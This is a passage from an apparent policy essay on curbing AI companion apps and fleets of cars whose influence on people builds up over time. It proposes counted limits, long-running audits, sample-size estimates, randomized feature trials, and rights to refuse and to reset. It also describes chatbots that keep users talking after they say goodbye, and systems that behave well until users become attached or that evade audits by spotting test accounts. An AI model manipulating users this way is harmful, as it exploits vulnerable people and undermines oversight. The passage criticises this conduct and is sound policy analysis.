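**Limits on cumulative influence** address the harm more directly. A companion app could be limited to saying only goodbye when the user says goodbye. Flourish's replies show that an app can work this way. A car company could limit how often its whole fleet merges in front of the same person. Such rules are easy to check because the machine's actions can be counted, but they are also easy to evade. An app can send a notification an hour later, and a car can creep instead of merging. A limit on how much the person changes would be harder to evade, but it brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

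Audits have so far been too short to catch influence that builds up. De Freitas and colleagues used new accounts or fresh conversations, and Rauh and colleagues returned to each app after 4 and 25 hours. Neither method would catch an app that behaved well until its user became attached to it. An auditor would have to keep accounts open for months and look at the users who changed most, because averages can hide harm to a small group.

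An auditor needs about 150 randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of including at least one susceptible person if 2% of users are susceptible, and about 2,000 if only 0.15% are. Scripted test accounts may not help, because a system that targets vulnerable people might not classify those accounts as vulnerable. Access to real users' records, with strict privacy protections, would solve that problem.

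Companies could also give a random group of users a version without the suspected feature and compare them with other users after six months. This would show whether the feature reduces people's contact with friends, which the Character.AI survey could not establish. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* adds that such checks should cover general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps.

A right to refuse must not depend on a person's willpower. In the goodbye experiment, people who wanted to leave stayed even though the screen showed a prominent button for ending the conversation. Chen and Hiniker give the example of Bumble, a dating app that shifts the burden to the company by automatically blurring nude images before the recipient sees them. A companion app could similarly end the session when the user says goodbye, before the chatbot can reply. Commuters have no button to press,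 so they would need a regulator or a complaints service that could tell the company to leave them alone.

**A right to reset** would require the robot to delete what it has learned about a person. This works well for an outdated model, and it removes information the robot has drawn out of someone. It doesn't undo what the person has learned, so a commuter who has learned to drive timidly would still brake the next morning. A reset could also be painful for people attached to a companion robot, who might lose years of shared memories along with what the system has learned about keeping them talking. Ideally they could keep the memories and delete the rest, but both may come from the same record of conversations.
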